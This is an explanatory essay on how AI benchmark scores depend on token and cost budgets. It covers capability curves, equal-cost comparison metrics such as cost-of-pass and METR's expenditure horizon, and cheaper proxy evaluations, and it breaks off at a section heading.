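OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It also compared o1 with people who had or were studying for doctorates in the field. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. Becker and his co-author point out that the humans had four times as long as agents had in the main tests. They consider this reasonable for 2025, when the best models stopped improving after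 a few hours, but expect that models from April 2026 could use much more time.

PaperBench's rules don't limit time or compute, so researchers set their own limits. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a lighter version of the benchmark, stopped agents after one hour because the original tests had shown little improvement beyond that point. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) allowed 24 hours per paper. Later models may keep improving past the point where earlier ones plateaued, so a limit based on the earlier models may be too low for them.

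The gap between human and agent spending is widest on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, while running the agents costs a few dollars at most. Becker and his co-author think that recent models might solve nearly all of WeirdML with a human-sized budget.

That is a prediction, as is their claim about PaperBench. They say METR doesn't yet know how far extra tokens can help, and they expect the largest gains on work that agents can divide into parts or approach by trying many options that each take little effort. AISI's experiments are consistent with this. Larger budgets raised scores on software and mathematics, but going beyond the usual budget brought no gains on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

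### Turning a curve into a decision

One objection to curves is that a buyer or regulator has to make a decision, and a curve doesn't say which point on it to use. But a buyer who knows what a solved task is worth can work out the best budget. If a solved task is worth $V$ dollars and a budget of $x$ tokens costs $c(x)$ dollars, the buyer should choose the budget that maximises

$$V \cdot S(x) - c(x)$$

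This is a simple case of a more general rule that METR sets out. The invented model from earlier scores 40%, 55% and 65% with 0.1 million, 1 million and 10 million tokens. If a million tokens costs $1 and every attempt uses its whole budget, a buyer who values a solved task at $20 gains an average of $7.90, $10 and $3 per attempted task after costs, so the middle budget is best. A buyer who values a solved task at $200 gains $79.90, $109 and $120, so the largest budget is best. A score published at only one budget would not have given both buyers the figure they needed.

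The formula assumes every extra point is worth the same. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to check the work. A regulator, though, must first decide whose budget matters, and it can't decide that from the curve. METR thinks one score at a reasonable budget is enough when the curve flattens early.

Curves are also harder to publish. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 covers dozens of benchmarks and up to six models, and a page with a chart for each row would be hard to read. Publishing scores at three budgets would add only two columns per model. A low fixed limit can also be useful. AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how long a cybersecurity task models can complete, because without the limit the models solved too many tasks for AISI to calculate the figure. AISI can keep that limit for tracking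 progress and still publish results at higher budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets within a wide shared range.

The objection that curves depend on the scaffold is correct. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and the open-source one. A curve for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in the wrong scaffold would have been misleading at every budget, but a single score has the same weakness. The remedy is to name the scaffold and, where money allows, draw a curve for each one.

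### Who publishes curves

By late 2026, curves were common among independent testers. Brown credits ARC Prize with being early to chart scores against cost. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists the cost per task and has separate entries for a model's reasoning settings, so readers can see several points on its curve. AISI has published a chart for a simulated attack on a corporate network that shows how many of the 32 steps each model had completed as it used more tokens, up to 100 million.

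Developers report scores across budgets less consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI published a curve showing how the chance of solving one famous geometry problem changed with compute. A month earlier, it had presented its main results for GPT-5.5 as a table of single scores. Brown says companies keep publishing such tables because people expect them.

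## The case for comparing models at equal cost

A capability curve shows what one model gains from extra compute. When evaluators compare several models, or several agents built on the same model, one may score higher only because its developers spent more. Supporters of equal-cost comparison want evaluators either to give every system the same budget or to publish each system's cost next to its score.

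### Buying accuracy by retrying

The argument is best known from *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper by a Princeton group (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The group re-ran three high-scoring agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem came with a few example tests. If a model's code failed them, LDB would debug it, LATS would explore alternatives, and Reflexion would have the model reflect on its mistake before trying again.

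The researchers then built much simpler agents. One asked the same model again, up to five times, until its code passed the example tests. Another did the same but made the model's output a little more random with each attempt, a strategy they called warming. A third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Nobody seemed to have compared the complex agents with plain retrying, though many people had credited their high scores to planning and reflection. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the complex methods might still help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

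Retrying can keep raising scores over a very large number of tries if something can recognise a right answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost nothing on its first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries, and over 30% with a million. They concluded that evaluators have to control for cost even if they don't care about money, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or a bigger budget.

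They recommend plotting accuracy against cost and looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. They also draw the frontier so that it bulges outward, because a user can mix two systems. Sending half of the tasks to a system that scores 60% for $1 and half to one that scores 70% for $5 gives an average of 65% for $3. A third system that scores 63% for $4 is therefore off the frontier.

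### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the same group later applied this method on a larger scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, for about $40,000 in total. Their software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and logs every model call and its cost. HAL shows accuracy against dollars and, separately, against tokens, but does not hold spending equal.

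The most expensive model the researchers ran was on the dollar frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the cost. The choice of scaffold could matter even more. On Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use websites, one scaffold with GPT-5 scored 42% and cost $171, while another with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% and cost $1,577, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

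Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, more than any other model, but a model can be on the frontier without scoring well. HAL's frontier starts from zero accuracy at zero cost, so it always includes the system with the most accuracy per dollar, which can be a very cheap model with a low score.

In HAL's most quoted finding, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The researchers tested four models at two effort settings each. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. For the three Claude models, the higher setting was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with none at the lower setting. The researchers also ran most configurations only once, so some of the differences may be noise. According to Hugging Face, the team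 had paused tests of new models by April 2026 to work on reliability. The result is good evidence that a higher setting may not improve accuracy on a given agent task, but we can infer little from it about budgets in the millions of tokens.

### How ARC-AGI reports cost

ARC Prize began requiring cost figures after the o3 preview in December 2024, when the same model produced two scores at very different prices. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the variable inference budget as the reason for this requirement. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. ARC Prize calculates these costs from public retail prices, not from what providers pay to run their models.

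ARC Prize also runs contests that cap spending on compute. It once gave the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Entrants can't have achieved this by outspending one another, although the limit may have changed between years.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show why evaluators have to measure cost and can't infer it from the effort setting. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total bills:

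| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra cost less to run at higher effort settings because, with more reasoning, it finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer model calls. The memory features, which keep the model's reasoning between moves and compact long histories, raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting shown.

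OpenAI had already complained about the standard scaffold in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in it and 38.3% with similar features switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet replied that models may use general-purpose settings from their own providers as long as evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. His position fits the equal-cost view because it lets each model run in the setup that suits it and relies on the reported cost to keep the comparison fair.

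### METR's menu of metrics

In its July 2026 note, METR describes several ways to reduce a curve of score against cost to one number, without recommending one. Let $s_A(x)$ be the agent's score when it spends $x$. The invented model from earlier sections, which costs $1 per million tokens, scores 40% when it spends 10 cents, 55% at $1 and 65% at $10.

**Score at fixed expenditure** is $s_A(\bar{x})$ for a chosen amount $\bar{x}$. At $1, the invented model scores 55%. Most benchmarks report this kind of score, often without stating $\bar{x}$.

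**Score at a practical plateau** is $s_A(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the spending at which the curve reaches its plateau. The invented model's curve has not reached a plateau by $10.

**Expenditure at fixed score** is the least the agent must spend to reach a target score $\bar{s}$, written $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$. It is at most $1 for a target of 55%, but it may not exist for a target of 90%, which the agent may never reach. Researchers who track falling prices use this metric.

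**Expenditure-adjusted score** charges the agent for what it spends. Let $U(s, x)$ be the value to a user of getting score $s$ after spending $x$. The adjusted score $\hat{s}_A$ is the score that a free model would need in order to be equally valuable:

$$U(\hat{s}_A, 0) = \max_{x \ge 0} U(s_A(x), x)$$

If a solved task is worth $V$ dollars and nothing else matters, this is the previous section's rule for choosing a budget, divided by $V$:

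$$\hat{s}_A = \max_{x \ge 0}\left(s_A(x) - \frac{x}{V}\right)$$

The adjusted score is 50% for the buyer in that section who valued a solved task at $20, and 60% for the one who valued it at $200. The adjusted score is the most complete of the four metrics, but an evaluator can't publish it without deciding what a success is worth, and users will disagree about that.

### Cost-of-pass

A ratio avoids having to choose $V$. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the expected cost of one attempt by its chance of success. For model $m$ on problem $p$,

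$$v(m,p) = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

where $C_m(p)$ is the expected cost of an attempt and $R_m(p)$ is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs $1/R_m(p)$ of them on average to get its first success, so the ratio is the expected price of one correct answer. For a problem that the model can't solve at all, the price is infinite. Erol and colleagues deal with this by including a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, and taking whichever of the model and the expert is cheaper for each problem.

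By this measure, a model with a higher price per token can cost less overall. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, the average cost was $2.03 with o3-mini and the expert available, and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and the expert, although GPT-4o mini had the lower price per token. On two-digit addition, however, where both models were almost always right, o3-mini cost about 20 times as much.

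Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting among three or four answers and found no saving on any of six datasets. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so they lower the cost-of-pass only if they more than triple the chance of success, which is impossible on a problem the model already solves at least a third of the time. Voting may still be worth paying for when a wrong answer would do serious harm, but cost-of-pass does not account for that harm.

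The metric can also favour models that are of little use. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at 5 cents an attempt has a cost-of-pass of $1, which looks excellent but is little help to someone who needs it to work on the first try. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such ratios can favour systems below the accuracy a user needs, and can hide how much accuracy extra spending buys among expensive systems. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost, with a minimum accuracy and a maximum cost marked.

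### A worked example

If model A succeeds on 60% of attempts at $1 each, and model B succeeds on 70% at $5 each, their costs-of-pass are $1.67 and $7.14.

A buyer who can make only one attempt should compare the expected gains instead. If a success is worth $V$ dollars, B is the better choice when

$$0.7V - 5 > 0.6V - 1$$

which means that $V$ must be more than $40. B charges $4 extra for 10 more points of success, so a buyer with valuable tasks should pay for it even though its cost-of-pass is over four times as high.

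Suppose the buyer has a perfect, free checker and can let A try once more if it fails. If the tries are independent, A fails both $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. A always makes the first attempt but needs the second only 40% of the time, so the expected cost is $1.40.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, one try | 60% | $1.00 |
| B, one try | 70% | $5.00 |
| A, up to two tries | 84% | $1.40 |

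With up to three tries, A reaches 93.6% for an expected $1.56. That is cheaper and more accurate than a single attempt by B, so A is the better choice whatever a success is worth. A second try raises B to 91% for an expected $6.50, which is still less accurate and more expensive than A. A leaderboard that showed only the single-attempt scores of 60% and 70% would have ranked the models in the wrong order for this buyer.

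The result depends heavily on the checker. Without one, the buyer doesn't know when to retry, or which of two different answers to keep, so the success rate falls back to 60%. A checker that costs money reduces the saving. The buyer has to check only A's first answer, since the second gets used either way. But if that check costs more than $3.60, A's two tries and the check together cost more than B's one try. Checking a program that has good tests costs almost nothing, while checking a legal memo may take an hour of a lawyer's time.

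Whether A's tries are independent matters as much. A 60% success rate could mean that A has a 60% chance on every task, or that it always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. In the second case, retrying adds nothing to the score and still costs $1.40. Real models are somewhere in between. If A can never solve 30% of the tasks and solves each of the rest about 86% of the time, two tries bring its score to 68.6%, and more tries can't raise it above 70%. To find out where a model falls between the two cases, an evaluator has to run each task several times and compare the results by task.

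The example also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is true of a programming exercise. But when the HAL researchers read their agents' logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, and trying again doesn't undo a booking.

### The expenditure horizon

Equal-cost comparison works between models and people as well, since a company may have to decide whether to spend its next $1,000 on tokens or on wages. METR (2026) proposed a measure for this choice, the expenditure horizon. If $s_H(x)$ is the score that people reach by spending $x$, the horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well:

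$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

The measure relies on agents being ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at large ones, which METR sees in most current tasks. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon.

METR tried an equal-cost comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. From these, it estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

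The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and had up to $10,000 and five days per run, with 32 high-end chips for experiments. METR re-ran their solutions many times because some apparent speedups were only noise, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Opus 4.8 had the highest, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3% at METR's rate. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain.

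These horizons are small next to the $250,000 or so of human effort that METR estimates for the whole contest. They also depend on the assumed price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon more than a hundredfold, and at the lowest price the two models' ranking reverses. METR still thinks choosing a standard is useful because it reduces a whole spending curve to one number, but I give the dollar figures themselves little weight.

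The accounting wasn't quite equal either, because METR charged the agents for their experiments, which made up 70–90% of most bills, but counted only labour for the humans. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, so the omission probably matters less than it seems. METR also thinks that a cheaper setup would have changed the horizons little, because most of the agents' gains came early and their curves then flattened. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the results are already dated, since METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

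### Equal dollars and unequal tokens

Models given the same budget in dollars can generate very different numbers of tokens. At the prices HAL used, $1 bought about 13,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.5 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus 4.1 was on HAL's token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran, but on the dollar frontier for only one.

*AI Agents That Matter* separates evaluations for choosing a product from evaluations for research. A company choosing a product needs to know what it costs in dollars, and any substitute measure can mislead. Mistral once promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters (the parameters used to process each token) as a stand-in for cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B look about equally expensive, when one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral. Researchers who want to know which design is better should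 control for compute instead, since prices also reflect a company's size and commercial strategy. I find this division convincing, but it means that "equal cost" can refer to either equal dollars or equal compute, and the two can rank the same models differently.

A price change can also reverse a ranking. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. If B's price fell by as much, B would cost $1 per attempt, the same as A, and be the better choice with or without retries. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing token counts alongside the dollar cost.

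Even with up-to-date prices, the cost of running a benchmark may differ from what a customer would pay. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model gets all the questions about a book together, so it has to read the book only once. Run this way, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as a model that reads the whole novel. When Kapoor and colleagues priced the questions one at a time, as readers would ask them, the lookup system was more than 20 times cheaper and about equally accurate.

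The more serious problem is holding spending equal at a low level. A cap that suits a cheap model may stop a stronger one before its extra ability shows, which can also distort measured progress between generations. METR notes some evidence that new models reach old scores for less money and also reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A test capped at what earlier models could use would not show that second improvement.

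ARC Prize's testing policy limits each evaluation run to $10,000, and it states on its leaderboard page that it shows only systems that cost less than that. Every Astra bill in the table above exceeds this limit. If ARC Prize had enforced it, readers would not have seen the 99.9% result.

Counting cost against a model avoids this problem, because an expensive result stays on the chart with its cost shown. But the evaluator still has to pay for the runs. HAL has no result for Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because the researchers estimated that the runs would cost about $20,000.

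## The case for cheaper substitute tests

Evaluators who can't afford the full test often run a cheaper one, called a proxy evaluation, and use it to estimate the full test's result. Defenders of proxy evaluations judge them by the decisions that result. If a $100 test and a $10,000 test would lead a developer to choose the same model, the developer doesn't need the expensive test to make that choice.

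The case for substitute tests is strongest when a team repeats a test. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *EarlyEval* that a team may run the same benchmark dozens of times in one development cycle as it adjusts its prompts, scaffold and model. Usually the team only needs to know whether its last change helped.

There are at least four ways to make a test cheaper:

- run only some of the benchmark's tasks
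- make each task lighter, for example by grading a program without running it
- replace an agent task with a question-and-answer test and predict the agent's score from the answers
- keep every task but set a low token cap

A score measured with a low token cap is a lower bound on the score with a higher cap, so the evaluator at least knows the direction of the error. Estimating the higher-cap score from low-cap runs is a separate problem. Most other substitutes can err in either direction, so researchers have to check them against the full test.

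### How to choose which tasks to keep

The simplest choice is a random sample, but some tasks reveal more than others. To find the useful ones, researchers borrow item response theory, a set of statistical models developed for standardised exams such as the SAT. It gives each test item a curve that relates a candidate's ability to the chance of a right answer. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, write the chance that model $l$ answers item $i$ correctly as

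$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \theta_l + \beta_i}}$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the model's ability, $\alpha_i$ sets how steeply the chance rises with ability, and a larger $\beta_i$ makes the item harder. (The paper lets ability have several dimensions, because a model may be good at one subject and poor at another, but one dimension is enough to show the idea.) Three invented items show what the formula does:

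| Item | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 2$) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Flat ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.5$) | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Very hard ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 8$) | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |

The steep item separates the weakest model from the strongest. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some high-ability models fail an item with a flat curve, so a right or wrong answer reveals little. The very hard item also reveals little about these three models, because they nearly always fail it.

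To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, researchers need many models' results on the whole benchmark. Polo and colleagues then group items with similar values and keep the item nearest the centre of each group, called an anchor. A new model answers only the anchors. If an anchor's group makes up 3% of the benchmark, the anchor counts for 3% of the estimated score. The answers also give an estimate of the model's ability, which the formula turns into predictions for the items the model was not given. The final estimate combines the anchor-based score with these predictions.

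Evaluators can also run a coarse test first and a larger one only where they need a finer result. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, designed such a procedure for HELM, a suite of language tests with about 65,000 examples. The procedure ranks a new model on a very small sample and stops if the model is clearly near the bottom. Otherwise it enlarges the sample in steps, and a model that may be the best gets the full test.

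### The results on question sets

Both methods worked well on the question sets of their day. Perlitz and colleagues tested theirs on seven models they hadn't used to design it. It cut compute by a factor of up to 200, and the ranks stayed close to those from the full test. Polo and colleagues cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100. Their estimates were off by about 2% on average and, with one exception, by no more than 4%. Their method also worked when they fitted it on older models and tested it on the most recent quarter of their sample.

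The factor of 200 should be read with care because the procedure saves the most on weak models. It is designed to give contenders for first place the full test, and those are usually the models people are most curious about. Even the full HELM could not reliably identify the best model, since a different, equally reasonable choice of datasets could easily have reversed the top two.

Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing examples from within each dataset hardly changed the ranking, but removing whole datasets did. An evaluator who wants a cheaper suite should therefore keep every kind of task and use fewer examples of each.

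### Agent tasks leave less to cut

An agent benchmark may have only 50 or 100 tasks, so nobody can shrink it 140-fold. Its results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset that works for one scaffold may not work for another. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) looked for a selection rule that would work across scaffolds, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds.

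He settled on keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This rule follows from item response theory, in which a task's information about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. That product is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and 0.09 when a tenth do.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test roughly 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. (Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5.) The rankings stayed close to the full ones, with average rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 on the benchmarks where the filter was usable. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. Random samples of the same size did nearly as well on average, but an unlucky draw could give a correlation as low as 0.54 on one web-browsing benchmark. Keeping only the hardest tasks was the worst strategy. The filter only works when a benchmark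 has enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four among its 65.

Shi and colleagues instead save money within each task by stopping runs early. In one of their examples, an agent spent 45 steps on a software repair but made its only change to the source code at step 23, and that change was correct. An evaluator who could recognise this would have stopped the run there. Their system, EarlyEval, trains two small statistical models on the logs of earlier agents. One detects signs of coming success, and the other detects signs of failure, such as repeating the same edit while the error message stays the same. When either model's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

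On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, this saved 26% of the steps and about a third of the input tokens. It changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A looser confidence threshold saved 63% of the steps, but the average error rose to 4.1 points.

On the other two benchmarks, the signs of success were unreliable, so Shi and colleagues used only the failure model to rank agents. Every wrong prediction then turns a success into a failure. On Terminal-Bench, when the training logs excluded the agent's own model, scores fell by 2 points on average. One of the top three agents lost 4.6 points and dropped one place in the ranking. For a team checking whether a new prompt helps, a saving of a quarter may be worth an error of this size, but the error would be harder to justify in a contest between leading agents.

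### Lighter versions of the task

PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, has a cheaper version called Code-Dev. In the full test, the agent's code has to run on a fresh machine and produce the paper's results. Code-Dev skips this step, and a grading model only reads the code and judges whether it looks correct. This removes the need for specialised chips and cuts the cost of grading from $66 to $10 per paper. Starace and colleagues also expected the agents' runs to take half as long, which would cut the cost of running an agent on all 20 papers from about $8,000 to $4,000.

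Code-Dev, the cheaper version, is a poor guide to the full test. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test, presumably because much of the code that looked right did not produce the right results. o1's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so either score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other ($0.48^2 \approx 0.23$). This correlation comes from a single model, so it can't show whether Code-Dev would rank several models correctly. Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a preliminary, noisy indication.

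A lighter version of a benchmark can also rank systems fairly similarly to the full version, even if its scores are on a different scale. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which tests systems on long algorithm-design problems, compares 73 results on its full and lite versions. The rank correlation was 0.87, but a gap of 100 points on one version corresponded on average to a gap of about 70 on the other. The paper advises readers to compare systems only within the same version.

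### Predicting agent scores from question tests

It would be cheapest to estimate how well a model works as an agent without running it as one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the possible scores missing. They found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in the scores. The first is roughly general ability, and the second is relative strength in some domains over others. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to fill in the missing scores.

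With results from five cheap tests, BenchPress recovered the models' published scores with a median error of 4.55 points. The five are four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and one set of programming exercises. This figure is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the five tests using the same table and counted those tests as having no error. In a stricter trial, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, plus five known scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points. (Here, too, the known scores counted as having no error.)

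This is decent evidence that question tests carry information about agent performance. For example, scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on mathematics exams, and Terminal-Bench scores show a similar but noisier correlation. But the median error covers all kinds of benchmark together, so it is not an error rate for agent tasks. When BenchPress selected benchmarks to reduce the median error, regardless of expense, the sixth was Terminal-Bench. It evidently added information missing from the first five, which were all question sets, puzzles or programming contests.

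BenchPress also cannot estimate how a model would perform with a hundred times as many tokens. The published scores come from different reasoning efforts and scaffolds, and the table keeps one setting per model, usually the one its developer features. BenchPress therefore estimates the score that someone would probably publish for the model.

### The right order with the wrong score

Most of these methods preserve rankings better than they preserve scores. A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks illustrates why. Past agents nearly always solved 30 tasks, had middling success on 40, and nearly always failed the other 30. An evaluator who follows Ndzomga's rule runs only the middle 40.

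| | Easy tasks solved (of 30) | Middling tasks solved (of 40) | Hard tasks solved (of 30) | Full score | Score on the middling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54% | 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 32 | 0 | 62% | 80% |
| Model C | 30 | 32 | 15 | 77% | 80% |

The short test puts A and B in the right order but makes the gap 20 points instead of 8. The evaluator can correct for this with a formula fitted to the two models:

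$$\text{full score} = 30 + 0.4 \times \text{short score}$$

This gives the right answer for both A and B. A newer model, C, then solves half of the hard tasks. C scores the same as B on the short test, and the formula predicts 62%, which is 15 points too low. The evaluator had dropped the hard tasks from the short test because no earlier model could solve them, and those are the tasks on which C is better.

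A milder version of the same problem appears in Ndzomga's data. When he predicted results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best methods still had an average rank correlation of 0.92. But they explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when the scaffold could be a familiar one. He argues that absolute scores are misleading anyway, because benchmarks contain faulty tasks and graders, and recommends publishing only the ranking from a short test. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know whether an agent will succeed half the time or three-quarters of the time.

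A larger token budget can have the same effect as a newer model. Tasks that every agent failed with 1 million tokens may be of middling difficulty with 10 million. If the evaluator chose the subset using the 1-million-token runs, the subset will leave out the tasks on which the extra compute makes a difference. EarlyEval has a similar weakness. It learns to recognize failure from past agents, so it could stop a newer agent that would go in circles for a long time and then recover. Anyone who raises the budget substantially should therefore reselect the tasks or retrain the predictor.

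### When a substitute is good enough

A substitute test should have a measured correlation with the full test, based on models similar to the new one. A high correlation across models of widely varying ability is weak evidence, because almost any test can separate a tiny model from a leading one. In the BenchPress data, the predicted scores put 92% of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, but only 84% when closer pairs were included. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were less than one point apart on SWE-Bench Pro, so a method with a typical error of nearly five points could not reliably show which was better on that benchmark.

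Knowing the direction and size of the error also helps, because the evaluator can then check whether it could change the decision. Suppose a company will pay for a security review of any agent that scores above 50% on an expensive test. Suppose also that in past comparisons, agents' scores on that test have always been between 5 points below and 15 points above their scores on a cheaper proxy.

- If the proxy score is 30%, the full score should be between 25% and 45%, and the company can skip the review.
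- If the proxy score is 60%, the full score should be between 55% and 75%, and the company can order the review straight away.
- If the proxy score is 40%, the full score could be anywhere from 35% to 55%, and the company has to run the full test.

The company needs the expensive test only when the proxy score falls between 35% and 55%. But that range is based on past models, and a model like C in the earlier example could fall outside it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each prediction a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time. Missing one time in ten is tolerable when a team is choosing which version of a model to keep training, but much less so when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

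The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. It asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures the ability they care about, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. If the link is indirect, the network asks for evidence that it holds.

The people who build these substitutes mostly reserve them for routine work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on software repairs, offers 80 tasks for debugging and quick checks and keeps the full set of 350 for final reporting. Shi and colleagues also want any score that people will cite to come from a complete run. Ndzomga would use the short test by default, but run the full benchmark at the start, for occasional checks, and whenever a new model makes a large jump.

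## How much extra compute raises scores, and on which tasks

A low token cap can substitute for a higher one only where the higher cap would add little to the score. The gain varies widely between benchmarks. When AISI ran five benchmarks with larger budgets than usual, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two of them and by almost nothing on two others.

### Seven benchmarks under one set of rules

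McFadyen and colleagues ran every model in the same simple scaffold, so that differences in software would not be confused with differences in compute. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

The model had tools for running commands and code on three of the five main benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. It had no tools on the other two. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic subjects, and the researchers left out the multiple-choice ones because a model could solve them by elimination. HealthBench Hard has medical conversations, which a grading model scores against checklists written by physicians.

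A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each submission, a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The researchers tested two conditions, with five runs per task in each:

- **With correctness feedback**, the software told the model whether its answer was right, and ended the run at the first right answer. On HealthBench it gave the number of points earned.
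- **Without feedback**, the software replied only that it had saved the answer.

They added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text. Ten models attempted these with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other is The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens per run. All the cybersecurity runs included feedback.

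### Gains beyond the usual budgets

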